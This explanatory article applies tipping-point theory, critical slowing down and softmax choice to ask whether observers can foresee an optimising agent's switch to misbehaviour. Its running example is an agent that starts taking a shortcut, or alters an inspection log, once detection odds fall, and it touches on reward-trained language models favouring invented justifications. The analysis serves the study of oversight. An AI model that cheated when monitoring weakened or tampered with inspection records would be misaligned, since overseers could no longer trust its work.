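# Whether early-warning signals of tipping points can anticipate strategy switches in optimising agents

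## What are early-warning signals, and what is a strategy switch?

An early-warning signal is a measurable change in a system's behaviour, such as wider fluctuations or slower recovery from disturbances, that comes before an abrupt transition. Climate scientists and ecologists began studying these signals as warnings between about 2003 and 2006, because the transitions that concerned them are damaging and hard to undo. They worked at first with computer models and later with real records, including those from ice cores and lakes. A strategy switch is an abrupt change in an agent's behaviour that happens when a slow change in conditions alters which strategy the agent ranks highest, and the agent drops the old one. An agent is anything that chooses among actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company, an animal or a computer program. A fishery that collapses and an employee who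 starts cutting corners can look alike from outside, because both can change little for years and then change suddenly. Whether the signals that precede the collapse also precede the corner-cutting depends on what produces those signals.

### A ball in a valley that grows shallow

When people harvest a wild animal population at a moderate rate, the population settles at a level where its growth just replaces the catch. That level is a resting state, which means the system stays there unless something disturbs it. The resting state is stable if the system returns to it after a small push. The harvest rate is a control parameter, an external condition that changes slowly and affects the system.

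*Prospects for Acoustically Monitoring Ecosystem Tipping Points* (Le Penru, Bury and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a harvested population to introduce the bifurcation, a parameter value at which a system's resting states appear, vanish or change stability. As harvesting intensifies, the stable population level falls, while a second, unstable level below it rises. A population that drops below the unstable level keeps shrinking instead of recovering. At a critical harvest rate the two levels meet and disappear, and the population crashes to a much lower stable level. Mathematicians call this a fold (or saddle-node) bifurcation. To bring the population back, the harvest rate has to drop well below the one that caused the crash, an effect known as hysteresis.

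The system's state is usually pictured as a ball in a hilly landscape. Valleys are stable resting states, hilltops are unstable ones, and random disturbances constantly jostle the ball. Changing the control parameter reshapes the landscape. As the system approaches a fold, the walls of the ball's valley flatten, so the ball rolls back to the bottom more and more slowly after each disturbance. This is called critical slowing down, and most early-warning signals are ways of detecting it.

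A specific landscape makes the picture exact. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, work with an equation that, in its simplest form, reads

dx/dt = x − x³ + φ,

plus noise, where x is the ball's position and the control parameter φ tilts the ground. At φ = 0 there are two equally deep valleys, at x = 1 and x = −1, with a hilltop between them at 0. Put the ball in the right-hand valley and lower φ slowly. The ground tilts to the left, and the bottom of the right-hand valley creeps from 1 towards 0.577. There, at φ ≈ −0.385, it merges with the hilltop and disappears, and the ball rolls away to about −1.15. To get it back by tilting alone, φ would have to climb all the way to +0.385. The left-hand valley has been the deeper one ever since φ fell below zero, yet the ball stayed where it was until its own valley vanished. Modellers call that rule the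 delay convention, in contrast to the Maxwell convention, under which a system jumps as soon as another optimum becomes better.

### Why variance and autocorrelation rise

Close to its bottom, almost any smooth valley has the shape of a parabola, and the pull back towards the bottom is then proportional to the distance from it. Let x now stand for that distance. The motion of the ball is

dx/dt = −kx + noise of size s,

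where k is the recovery rate, which measures how steeply the valley curves, and the noise is a stream of small random kicks with no memory of one another. Without noise, a displacement shrinks as exp(−kt), so 1/k serves as a recovery time. A bifurcation of the fold type is the point at which k reaches zero.

Two quantities follow. The first is the variance, the average squared distance from the bottom. The kicks add s² to it in every unit of time, while the pull of the valley removes 2k times whatever variance there already is. The two balance when s² = 2k × variance, which gives

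variance = s²/(2k).

The other quantity is lag-1 autocorrelation, which measures how closely each measurement resembles the one before it, on a scale where 0 means no resemblance and 1 means a perfect match. Of any displacement the ball has now, a fraction exp(−k) is left one time unit later. Everything else in the later position comes from new kicks, which are unrelated to the old position. Hence

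lag-1 autocorrelation = exp(−k).

Le Penru and colleagues derive the same two formulas by solving the equation directly, writing λ for −k. As k falls towards zero, the variance grows without limit and the autocorrelation approaches 1. The table below gives values for s = 1. Its last column shows the tilt φ at which the two-valley landscape has recovery rate k. In that landscape, k equals 3x² − 1 at the bottom of the valley.

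| Recovery rate k | Recovery time 1/k | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Tilt φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.61 | −0.354 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 0.90 | −0.384 |

(Noise of size 1 keeps the arithmetic simple. In the two-valley landscape it would throw the ball out at once. A weaker noise multiplies every variance by the same factor, s², and leaves the proportions as they are.)

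As the last column shows, the tilt has already covered 92% of the distance to the fold when the variance has quadrupled, and the further fivefold increase comes in the remaining 8%. This is typical of folds. In *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026) restate the general rule that k shrinks in proportion to the square root of the remaining distance, so that distance has to fall to a quarter for the variance to double. If conditions drift at a steady pace, most of the warning therefore comes late.

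Unlike variance, autocorrelation does not depend on s, the strength of the random disturbances. Suppose the variance rises from 0.25 to 1. The valley may have become shallower, with k falling from 2 to 0.5, or the disturbances may have become stronger, with s rising from 1 to 2. Variance cannot distinguish these cases, but autocorrelation can, because it rises from 0.14 to 0.61 in the first case and stays at 0.14 in the second. Researchers often report the two measures together for this reason, as Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024) note in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, a review of two decades of such work.

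Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen note that the derivation also requires the noise to be much faster than the system, and the system to be much faster than the drift in the control parameter. If the noise is too slow, successive kicks resemble one another and add autocorrelation that has nothing to do with the valley. If the drift is too fast, the ball never settles into the statistics of the current landscape. The second condition gets harder to meet as the fold approaches, because the system takes longer and longer to recover. Meanwhile the hilltop beside the ball sinks, so an ordinary run of kicks is increasingly likely to carry the ball over before the valley disappears. An analyst has to gather enough data before that happens, which Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen liken to a "race against the clock".

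Some transitions happen without a gradual approach to a bifurcation. A single large shock can push a system out of a stable state that has not itself changed, with little or no warning. A control parameter can also change so fast that the system fails to keep up with its shifting stable state. Dakos and colleagues call the first case noise-induced tipping and the second rate-induced tipping, and point out that researchers developed most early-warning signals for gradual approaches.

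### Measuring the signals

The most direct test for slowing down is to push the system and time its return. This is feasible in a laboratory, but in the field it is hard to apply a clean push or know the system's resting state. Analysts therefore usually treat natural fluctuations as a long series of small pushes and estimate k from their statistics.

Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for detecting early warnings of critical transitions in time series*, set out the standard procedure and test it on a simulated natural resource under grazing. They raise the grazing rate steadily over 1,000 time steps, past a fold at a rate of about 2.604, and the resource collapses at around step 970. The analysis uses only the data from before the collapse. They first subtract a smooth trend, because a slow drift in the average would otherwise show up as autocorrelation. They then slide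 a window half as long as the record (485 points here) along the series one step at a time, computing the variance and lag-1 autocorrelation within the window at each step. This produces a time series for each indicator, showing how it changed as the transition approached.

Analysts commonly use Kendall's τ to judge whether an indicator is rising. It is the share of all pairs of points in the series in which the later point is higher, minus the share in which it is lower. A series that always rises scores 1, one that always falls scores −1, and one with no trend scores near 0. In the grazing simulation, autocorrelation scored 0.94 when the trend was removed and 0.91 when it was left in.

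However, high scores can easily arise by chance. Neighbouring windows share nearly all their points, so the indicator drifts smoothly up or down even when stability isn't changing. The remedy is to generate many artificial series that resemble the real one but have no trend in stability, run the same procedure on them, and count how often they score at least as high.

Measurements must also come at shorter intervals than the system's slowest recovery time. For a system sampled once every five time units, the relevant autocorrelation is exp(−5k). The three rows of the table would then show 0.00, 0.08 and 0.61 instead of the 0.14, 0.61 and 0.90 that frequent sampling gives, and the early part of the decline in k would be invisible.

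The most informative ecological test is a whole-lake experiment described in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011). Researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored an unaltered neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals were evident in the manipulated lake more than a year before its food web had fully changed. The researchers knew what was driving the change because they were causing it, and the reference lake had the same weather. Few field studies have either advantage, but the experiment covered only one pair of lakes.

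The climate evidence reaches much further back and is rougher. Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008), in *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, examined eight ancient shifts, including the onset of polar ice caps some 34 million years ago, the ends of four glaciations, and the drying of North Africa about 5,000 years ago. They reconstructed each from sediments or ice cores, slid a window of half the record's length along the data from before the shift, and found rising autocorrelation in all eight cases. They then compared each trend with 1,000 artificial series. The three most detailed records stood out clearly: the end of the warm "greenhouse" climate (τ = 0.83), the end of the last glaciation (0.80) and the end of the cold spell known as the Younger Dryas (0.69). The researchers acknowledged that about half of the eight trends could well be chance. The North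 African record has only around 30 usable points before the shift, almost a century apart. However, the combined probability of the eight results arising by chance was about 0.003, and the team also found rising autocorrelation in three climate models that they drove slowly across a known threshold.

Later work has applied the method well beyond lakes and ice. Early-warning signals performed well in most of the case studies that Dakos and colleagues reviewed in 2024, but nearly all of those studies looked back at transitions that had already happened, which is different from forecasting one in advance. In June 2026, 61 experts met for a workshop on the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. They broadly agreed that such statistical signals are "not yet fit for purpose" in real-world use, partly because they feared false alarms (MacGilchrist,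 Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation*).

### What a strategy switch is

The ball responds to the slope under it without comparing valleys, and every signal in the table comes from that response. An optimising agent chooses by comparing its options, so describing it requires a few new terms.

An agent's objective is the rule that assigns a reward, such as profit for a firm or points for a game-playing program, to each outcome. The value of an action or strategy is the total reward the agent can expect from it, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. The argmax is the option with the highest value, or the set of such options if several tie. An exact optimiser always takes an option with the highest value, however different it is from its last choice. The value gap is the value of the agent's current strategy minus the value of the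 best alternative. While the gap is positive, the agent has no reason to change. A strategy switch occurs when the agent changes strategy because it now ranks a different one highest. A mistaken action that the agent later corrects is not a switch, because the ranking has not changed. The objective can stay the same during a switch, since a different strategy may now have a higher value under that same objective.

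A small example shows the whole mechanism. Each month an agent can do its work honestly, which earns a certain 6, or take a shortcut. The shortcut earns 10 if nobody notices and 0 if an inspector catches it. Let q be the probability that the inspector does. The agent knows q, treats each month separately and cares only about its expected earnings. Then

value of honest work = 6

value of the shortcut = (1 − q) × 10 + q × 0 = 10 − 10q

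value gap = 6 − (10 − 10q) = 10q − 4.

The detection probability q is the control parameter here, as the harvest rate was for the animals. The gap is zero at q = 0.4, where the argmax contains both options. It contains only honest work above that value and only the shortcut below it. An agent that disliked gambling, or that would lose its job if caught, would still have a threshold, but at a different value of q.

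Now suppose the inspectors' budget shrinks, so that q falls from 0.9 by one percentage point a month. At the start, the shortcut is worth 1 and honest work is worth 6, a gap of 5. After twenty months, q is 0.7, the shortcut is worth 3, and the gap is 3. After forty months the gap is 1, and in the fiftieth month q reaches 0.4 and the gap closes. If the agent breaks the tie by carrying on as before, it switches in month fifty-one, when the shortcut is worth 6.1, and takes the shortcut every month after that.

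Like k, the value gap shrinks to zero as the transition approaches. But k governs how the ball moves at every moment, so its effect is visible in every wobble. The gap is the difference between the values of two actions, one of which the agent has not yet taken. While the gap fell from 5 to 0, the agent did the same work each month and earned the same 6. This raises the question of whether an observer could have seen anything in those fifty months that pointed to the switch in the fifty-first.

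## Does an exact optimiser give any sign before it switches?

In the two-valley landscape, the best option changes well before the old one loses its stability.

### Jumping at a tie, or at the end of the valley

Write the height of the landscape as

V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 − hx.

A ball rolling on it obeys dx/dt = x − x³ + h, the earlier equation with the tilt now called h. The ball starts in the left-hand valley, and the ground tips to the right as h rises. We can turn this into a choice by treating low ground as good. The value of standing at x is then −V(x), the two strategies are the two valley bottoms, and the value gap is the left valley's depth minus the right's. The slope is zero at a valley's bottom, so x³ − x = h, and the recovery rate k there is 3x² − 1, as before.

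| Tilt h | Bottom of left valley | Recovery rate k | Recovery time 1/k | Value gap | Hilltop's height above left valley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −1.09 | 2.55 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | 1.32 | 0.76 | −0.40 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | 0.86 | 1.17 | −0.59 | 0.03 |
| 0.385 | −0.58 | 0 | infinite | −0.75 | 0 |

The right-hand valley becomes the deeper one at h = 0. Under the Maxwell convention the system jumps there, from x = −1 to x = 1, while k is still 2 and small disturbances still die away quickly. Under the delay convention it stays until k reaches zero at h = 0.385. Hagstrom and Levin (2021), in *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions*, work through the same landscape as a model of a magnet and come to the same conclusion. Recovery times stay finite where the two minima tie, and they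 grow without limit only where the occupied minimum disappears. (They give the recovery time near that point as proportional to 1/distance. The landscape itself gives 1/√distance, the usual rule for a fold.)

An exact optimiser follows the Maxwell convention by definition, because it compares the valleys and takes the deeper one. It therefore switches before the slowing down begins.

The table shows k falling from 2.55 to 2 before the tie, but this fall has no bearing on where the tie comes. If the left-hand valley is unchanged, raising the floor of the right-hand valley by 0.4 moves the tie to about h = 0.2, and lowering it by 0.4 moves the tie to about h = −0.2. A ball in the left-hand valley wobbles in exactly the same way in all three landscapes, so they can't be told apart from any statistic of its wobbling.

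An exact optimiser also has no recovery time that could lengthen. If something pushes it off its best option, it returns at its next decision, whatever the distance and whatever the value of h. Its choice does still follow a fluctuating condition. If h jitters a little, the best x jitters by 1/k times as much, and the variance of the agent's choices therefore rises by about 60% between h = −0.2 and h = 0. But this trend, too, is the same for every height of the right-hand valley. It disappears when the agent chooses from a short list of separate options, as in the inspection example, where the agent either does honest work or takes the shortcut and has no options in between.

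An exact optimiser can show signs before it switches in two circumstances. If the condition fluctuates enough to cross the point where the two strategies are equally good and come back, the agent will briefly adopt the other strategy before settling on it, which is a form of flickering. The agent may also face the same choice in several places. If the chance of detection is always ten percentage points lower at a second site, and falls by one point a month at both, the agent starts taking the shortcut at the second site ten months earlier than at the first. An observer who watches both sites therefore gets ten months' notice, even though the agent's behaviour at the first site has not yet changed.

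### Which systems wait

The landscape alone does not determine which convention applies. Fernández and Fort (2009), in *Catastrophic Phase Transitions and Early Warnings in a Spatial Ecological Model*, point out that the modeller has to add the rule, and that some physical systems follow each convention.

In 1976, Christopher Zeeman described a toy he had built from a cardboard disc that turns on a pin (Zeeman, in *Catastrophe Theory*). Two rubber bands are attached near the disc's rim. The far end of one is fixed to the board, and the operator moves the far end of the other. The disc settles at a local minimum of tension. As the operator moves the band across, a second resting position appears and eventually has lower tension than the first, but the disc stays where it is because a ridge of higher tension separates the two. It swings over only when the ridge has gone. Zeeman applied the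 same rule to a dog that is both enraged and afraid. In his model, an attacking dog that grows more afraid keeps attacking until attack is no longer a stable behaviour, and then it flees. An exact optimiser would flee sooner, at the point where attack and flight were equally good.

Fernández and Fort note that water generally boils at the same temperature at which its vapour condenses, in line with the Maxwell convention, although a careful experimenter can heat the liquid past that point without boiling it.

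The physicist Robert Gilmore treated the two conventions in 1979 as extremes, with real systems in between. Where a system falls depends on whether noise can carry it over the hilltop in the time available. Hendrik Kramers's standard formula gives the average waiting time. With noise of size 0.2, a ball in the left valley waits about 1.2 million time units at h = 0 but only about 350 at h = 0.2, where the hilltop is lower. If h rises from 0 to 0.385 within 100 units, the ball will probably stay in the left valley until near the end of the rise, but if the rise takes 100 million units, it will cross close to the tie.

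Slow change therefore favours the Maxwell convention wherever there is noise. Fernández and Fort state the opposite, but this is inconsistent with the waiting times. It also conflicts with an analysis in *Beyond the Fokker-Planck equation* of a related case, in which a single valley splits into two and the ball stays for a while on the new hilltop between them. The paper predicts that a slow enough sweep should suppress this delay.

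Systems spread out in space can also switch before their current state loses stability. In *Predicting catastrophic shifts*, Weissmann and Shnerb (2015) model dry land that can be either vegetated or bare. Local disturbances create patches of bare soil, and once bare soil is the more stable state, large patches spread and take over. In their model this can happen from a stress level of 222, whereas uniform vegetation would survive to 250. They conclude that warnings based on slow recovery will miss this shift.

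That claim is a little too strong, given their own equation. The recovery rate of uniform vegetation is 1,000 with no stress, 222 at the crossing and 0 at a stress of 250. Recovery has slowed more than fourfold by the time bare soil can take over, so an observer would see a trend. But the observer could not tell from the trend where the crossing is, because nothing distinguishes a rate of 222 from the rates on either side.

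Weissmann and Shnerb propose watching patches of vegetation instead. Patches below a critical size tend to shrink, and larger ones tend to grow. This critical size increases without limit as the crossing approaches. The method relies on the two states competing where observers can see them, so it can't be used on an agent that never tries the alternative strategy.

### The claim that abrupt transitions never slow down

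Physicists call a transition first-order if the state jumps, as when water boils, and second-order if it changes continuously, as when a heated magnet gradually loses its magnetism. A strategy switch is a jump, like a first-order transition. If first-order transitions never showed slowing down, then neither exact optimisers nor any other agents that change strategy abruptly would show it before they switch.

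*Entropy Collapse* (Truong and Truong, 2025), in a version revised in March 2026, concludes that variance and autocorrelation cannot warn of a sudden loss of diversity in systems that feed on their own output, such as a language model that trains repeatedly on text it has generated. The reason given is that "First-order transitions have no CSD signatures" (CSD stands for critical slowing down). The paper models such a system as a set of probabilities over N options. Each step raises every probability to the power α, which makes common options more common, rescales the results to add up to 1, and mixes in a fraction β of fresh variety spread evenly over the options. An even spread over all N options is stable until α reaches 1/(1 − β), beyond which nearly all the probability collects on one option. With 50 options and β = 0.003, the entropy, a measure of diversity, drops at once by about 70%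 of its maximum.

Truong and Truong's first theorem undermines their argument. It shows that each step multiplies a small deviation from the even spread by (1 − β)α. If small random disturbances keep arriving, that factor is the lag-1 autocorrelation of the fluctuations, and it reaches 1 exactly at the threshold. With β = 0.003, it is 0.50 at α = 0.5, 0.90 at α = 0.9 and 0.99 at α = 0.99. Over the same range, the variance rises from 1.3 to 5.1 to 39 times that of a single disturbance. These quantities are finite at every α below the threshold, as Truong and Truong say, but they grow without limit as α approaches it, which is what critical slowing down means. Truong and Truong also cite the fold as an example of a second-order transition for which the usual warnings remain valid, although a system at a fold jumps and shows hysteresis, as theirs does.

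Laboratory evidence agrees with the theorem. In *Critical Slowing Down at the Abrupt Mott Transition*, Kundu, Bar and colleagues (2023) examined vanadium sesquioxide, a compound that changes abruptly from a metal to an insulator at about 153 kelvin on cooling and back again at about 162 kelvin on heating. The change releases or absorbs a large amount of heat, which marks it as a first-order transition. They held samples at a series of fixed temperatures and recorded small fluctuations in electrical resistance. Near the transition the fluctuations grew larger and slower, both on cooling and on heating. In a separate experiment they changed the temperature quickly, by 50 kelvin a minute, and timed how long the material took to settle at the new temperature. That time also lengthened near the transition. They attribute these results to long-range strains inside the crystal, which keep it in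 the old state almost until that state loses stability, so it nearly follows the delay convention.

Two more cases come from simulations. Hagstrom and Levin model a bundle of fibres that share a load equally, each with its own breaking point. As the load rises, single breakages set off cascades, and the average cascade grows as total failure approaches. In the run they report, the bundle failed at 0.250 on their time scale. With data up to 0.10, a smooth curve with no failure fitted better than a model with one. From 0.15 onwards, the model with a failure fitted better, and its predicted failure time approached the true one. *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* (2022) describes neural networks trained to recognise approaching transitions in a simulated magnet. Networks trained on first-order transitions did about as well as those trained on second-order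 ones.

Even so, slowing down does not reliably accompany first-order transitions. *Asymptotic forms and scaling properties of the relaxation time near threshold points* (2009) explains that when each part of a system interacts only with its near neighbours, noise triggers the jump early and obscures the lengthening of recovery times. Slowing down can also precede a change with no jump. *Cusps and butterflies* (Petraitis and Dudgeon, 2015) lists it among the features that catastrophes share with smooth, threshold-like shifts.

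So the order of a transition does not determine whether there is a warning. A system slows critically if it stays in its resting state until that state loses stability. Exact optimisers give no warning because they switch when two strategies tie, before the current one loses stability. An agent that jumped just as far but switched later might give one.

### From rewards to values to actions

The landscape has one dimension and two valleys. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves a general version of the result for agents that act repeatedly in a changing situation. At each step, the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of the same reward now. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The optimal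 value of an action is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and chooses optimally afterwards.

Rewards determine these values, the values determine the argmax, and the policy selects from it. Xu asks which of these steps can turn a small change into a large one.

Values pass the test (Proposition 2.4). Suppose someone alters the rewards, but no single reward by more than e. Let D be the largest resulting change in any action's value. That change has two sources: the immediate reward, which has moved by at most e, and the value of whatever comes next, which has moved by at most D and counts only γ times as much. So D ≤ e + γD, which rearranges to

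D ≤ e/(1 − γ).

Halve the alteration and the bound halves as well. Values therefore never jump when rewards change smoothly.

The argmax is upper hemicontinuous, which satisfies half of the test (Lemma 2.5). This means that an option that stays optimal as the rewards approach a limit is still optimal at the limit. Xu applies Berge's maximum theorem, a standard result about how the solutions of an optimisation problem change with the problem. The theorem requires that values vary continuously and that the set of options is compact, a technical condition that every finite list meets. It also guarantees that the argmax is never empty.

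That is why the argmax in the inspection example must contain both options at the threshold of 0.4, where the range in which honest work is best meets the range in which the shortcut is best. The lemma also implies that a smoothly changing exact optimiser with a finite list of options cannot switch directly to one that was clearly inferior a moment ago. It must first pass through a tie, where the value gap is zero.

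The set of optimal options is not lower hemicontinuous at a detection probability of 0.4. Lower hemicontinuity would require both options that are optimal at 0.4, the shortcut and honest work, to remain optimal at nearby probabilities. But the shortcut is no longer optimal at 0.401, and honest work is no longer optimal at 0.399. The set therefore shrinks abruptly, and any agent that was using the dropped option has to switch.

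When an exact optimiser has a finite list of actions, its policy gives no gradual warning of a switch, because its choice in a given state stays the same until another action ties for best. Xu shows that the policy varies continuously with the rewards where the best action is unique in every state and stays unique under small changes to the rewards (Theorem 2.7). Since the agent cannot move gradually from one separate action to another, a policy that varies continuously must stay constant there.

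At a tie, the policy can jump (Proposition 2.9). Xu's proof starts with an agent that picks the first of two tied actions. It raises the value of the second by a small amount ε, leaves the values of the other tied actions unchanged, and works out which rewards would produce these new values. These rewards differ from the original ones by at most (1 + γ)ε, so the change can be arbitrarily small, but the agent must now take the second action because it is the only best one. Choosing at random among tied actions does not prevent the jump. An agent that tosses a coin at the tie goes from taking the second action half the time to always taking it, however small the change (Proposition 2.10).

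Xu developed the theory for language models that learn from rewards, where the state is the text so far and an action is the next word or piece of a word. Ties should be common in this setting, because a model rewarded only for a correct final answer receives the same reward whether it reasons soundly or invents a justification afterwards. A slight extra reward can then determine which of the two the optimal policy contains. The theorems describe optimal policies, but training approaches such a policy through many small adjustments, so a jump in the optimum need not appear as a jump in the model. Xu also proves that entropy regularisation, a bonus for acting randomly, makes the policy vary continuously again.

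### How much change a gap can absorb

Since values cannot jump, a positive gap offers some protection, and the bound on D gives its size. Let g be the gap between the agent's current action and the best alternative. If no reward changes by more than e, the value of the current action falls by at most e/(1 − γ), and the value of the alternative rises by at most the same amount. The gap therefore shrinks by at most 2e/(1 − γ), and it cannot close as long as

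e < g(1 − γ)/2.

For a gap of 2 the guarantee looks like this:

| Discount γ | Rough horizon 1/(1 − γ), in steps | Reward change that a gap of 2 is sure to survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | below 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | below 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | below 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | below 0.001 |

The guarantee weakens as the agent looks further ahead, because a small change in every reward adds up over the whole horizon. Real choices can also reach the guarantee's limit. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 must choose permanently between an option with a reward of 1.00 per step and one with a reward of 0.98. The options are worth 100 and 98, a gap of 2. Lowering the first reward by 0.01 and raising the second by 0.01 makes both worth 99.

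Many choices are much less sensitive than that. In the inspection example, this month's decision has no effect on later months, so any change in later rewards affects both options equally and leaves the gap between them the same, even for an agent that looks far ahead. Only the present month's rewards matter, and a gap of 2 is safe against any change below 1, a hundred times what the general formula allows at a discount of 0.99. Even this limit is cautious, because it allows for both rewards moving toward each other, and here the wage for honest work stays fixed. The gap is 2 when the detection probability is 0.6, and each further month of budget cuts adds 0.1 to the expected reward of the shortcut. The change therefore reaches 1 after ten months, but the two options tie only after twenty.

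A small margin therefore means that the guarantee is weak, but the agent may still be far from switching. Knowing how far requires knowing which rewards are changing, in which direction, and how much the agent's future depends on its present choice. The formula also assumes that actions keep leading to the same states and that the gap g is known, though an outsider would first have to measure it.

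### Three ways for a gap to close

Whether the gap itself could serve as a warning depends on how it reaches zero.

The shrinking inspection budget closes the gap gradually, by 0.1 a month. Anyone who knew the gap for the first twenty months could extend a line through the figures and predict the switch thirty months ahead. The line is straight only because the value of the shortcut happens to rise in proportion as detection falls. Other gaps will follow curves, and a new budget could reverse the trend. But Proposition 2.4 shows that the gap can't jump as long as the options stay the same and the rewards change smoothly, so there is a trend to follow.

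A newly discovered option removes that protection. Suppose that in month twenty, with the gap at 3, a colleague shows the agent how to alter the inspection log. The shortcut is now safe and brings in 9 after the colleague's share. This immediately raises the value of the best alternative to honest work from 3 to 9, and the gap falls from 3 to −3. Xu's continuity results do not apply because they assume a fixed list of actions. In the landscape, a deeper valley has opened elsewhere, while the agent's current valley has kept its shape. The earlier values of the gap were accurate but did not signal this change, because they compared honest work only with the options the agent knew.

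A sudden change of belief has the same effect without any new option. The agent acts on its estimate of the detection probability, which may differ from the true value. Say it is 95% sure that the inspectorate is still active. An active inspectorate sends an inspector in nine months out of ten, and the inspector catches any shortcut. If the inspectorate has closed, nobody comes. The agent therefore puts the chance of detection at 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, which makes the gap 4.55. A month with no visit is ten times more likely if the inspectorate has closed, so after one such month the agent's confidence that it is active drops to 66%, and the gap to 1.90. After a second such month, confidence is 16% and the gap is −2.56.

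The agent now takes the shortcut. It may be mistaken, since an active inspectorate will miss two months in a row about once in a hundred times. Just two observations moved the gap from a comfortable lead to a clear deficit, so an analyst would have almost no data for fitting a trend. Weaker evidence would have shifted the belief in small steps over many months, and the gap would have narrowed much as it did under the shrinking budget.

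## Does randomness in choice create a warning?

The exact optimiser in the inspection example never takes the shortcut during fifty months of budget cuts. A less consistent agent would sometimes take it. If it did so more often as the two options became closer in value, an observer could track the narrowing gap by counting the shortcuts.

### The softmax rule

A standard model of inconsistent choice is the softmax rule, under which an agent chooses at random but favours options with higher values. For two options it reads

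P(shortcut) = 1/(1 + exp(gap/temperature)).

The gap is the value of honest work minus the value of the shortcut. The temperature, measured in the same units, sets how random the choice is. At a very high temperature, the agent picks each option about half the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the agent becomes an exact optimiser.

With a gap of 10q − 4, where q is the chance of detection, the rule gives these probabilities:

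| Detection probability q | Value gap | P(shortcut) at temperature 0.5 | P(shortcut) at temperature 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.005% | practically zero |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.8% | practically zero |
| 0.5 | 1 | 12% | 2 in a billion |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 27% | 0.005% |
| 0.42 | 0.2 | 40% | 1.8% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

So there is a warning, and its length depends on the temperature. Under the rule, an agent chooses the shortcut 1% of the time when the gap is 4.6 times the temperature, which is 2.3 at temperature 0.5 and 0.23 at temperature 0.05. The gap closes by 0.1 a month, so the agent at temperature 0.5 reaches the 1% mark 23 months before the tie, and the agent at 0.05 reaches it about two months before. Any other percentage gives the same ten-to-one ratio, because P depends only on the gap divided by the temperature.

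However, the agent makes only one choice a month. At temperature 0.5, it takes about three shortcuts on average before the tie, and there is a 50% chance that it has taken the first by the time q is 0.5, ten months earlier. At temperature 0.05, there is an 86% chance that it takes none before the tie.

Randomness also blurs the switch itself. Ten months after the tie, the agent with temperature 0.5 still does honest work 12% of the time.

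### How many trials it takes

The chance of seeing no shortcut in n independent choices is (1 − P)ⁿ, or roughly exp(−nP) when P is small. This falls to 5% when nP is about 3, so an observer must watch about 3/P choices for a 95% chance of seeing at least one shortcut. At temperature 0.5, that is about 170 choices when q = 0.6 and 25 when q = 0.5. At temperature 0.05 and q = 0.5, it is about 1.5 billion.

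The same arithmetic applies to testing very reliable systems. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) considers language models that should answer correctly 99.999% of the time. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, testers need 300,000 trials just to make one failure likely, and the paper describes the cost of a precise estimate by plain sampling as prohibitive.

More trials help less than one might hope. Turning the formula around, n trials will probably reveal an exception once the gap is below

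temperature × ln(n/3).

At temperature 0.5, 3,000 trials are enough for a gap of about 3.5, and 30,000 are enough for a gap of 4.6. Each tenfold increase in trials adds only 2.3 times the temperature to the gap they can cover.

The observer also can't infer the size of the gap from a single frequency, because a rate of 1.8% fits both a gap of 2 at temperature 0.5 and a gap of 0.2 at temperature 0.05. The trend is more useful. Under the softmax rule, the log-odds ln(P/(1 − P)) equal minus the gap divided by the temperature, so in this example they follow a straight line as q falls. At temperature 0.5, they are −4 at q = 0.6 and −2 at q = 0.5, so the line reaches zero at q = 0.4, where the options tie. With 1,000 choices observed at each of the two settings, the estimated threshold would usually fall within 0.03 of the true one. The observer doesn't need to know the temperature, but the temperature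 has to stay constant and the gap has to keep closing in the same way.

### Wider fluctuations without slower recovery

Score each shortcut as 1 and each month of honest work as 0. The variance of the scores is P(1 − P), which at temperature 0.5 rises from 0.018 at q = 0.6 to 0.105 at q = 0.5 and 0.25 at the tie. The lag-1 autocorrelation stays at zero for any fixed q, because each month's choice is a fresh draw. (If q drifts while the observer collects data, the drifting average adds some autocorrelation, which disappears with the trend.)

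The lapses are an early-warning signal without critical slowing down, at least for an agent whose past choices don't alter its later values. Nothing is recovering more slowly, because after a shortcut the agent is exactly as likely to work honestly next month as it would have been anyway. For the ball in the valley, rising variance with flat autocorrelation meant that the disturbances were stronger and the valley was unchanged. An analyst who interpreted the same pattern that way here would wrongly conclude that no transition is coming.

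Ecologists have studied something similar, which they call flickering. *Maintaining human wellbeing as socio-environmental systems undergo regime shifts*, by Tilman, Krueger and colleagues (2023), simulates a natural resource, such as pasture, under random shocks. At a harvesting rate of 1.95, the resource occasionally collapses briefly and recovers. At 2.45 the collapses last longer, and at 3.1 the collapsed state is the only stable one. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes a similar pattern in a real lake, whose sediments contain traces of swings between clear and turbid water that began years before the lake turned turbid for good.

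*Flickering gives early warning signals of a critical transition* (2012) distinguishes flickering, in which a system switches between states in response to relatively large impacts, from critical slowing down. Strong noise can cause flickering far from any bifurcation, and *Flickering as an early warning signal* treats critical slowing down as irrelevant in that case.

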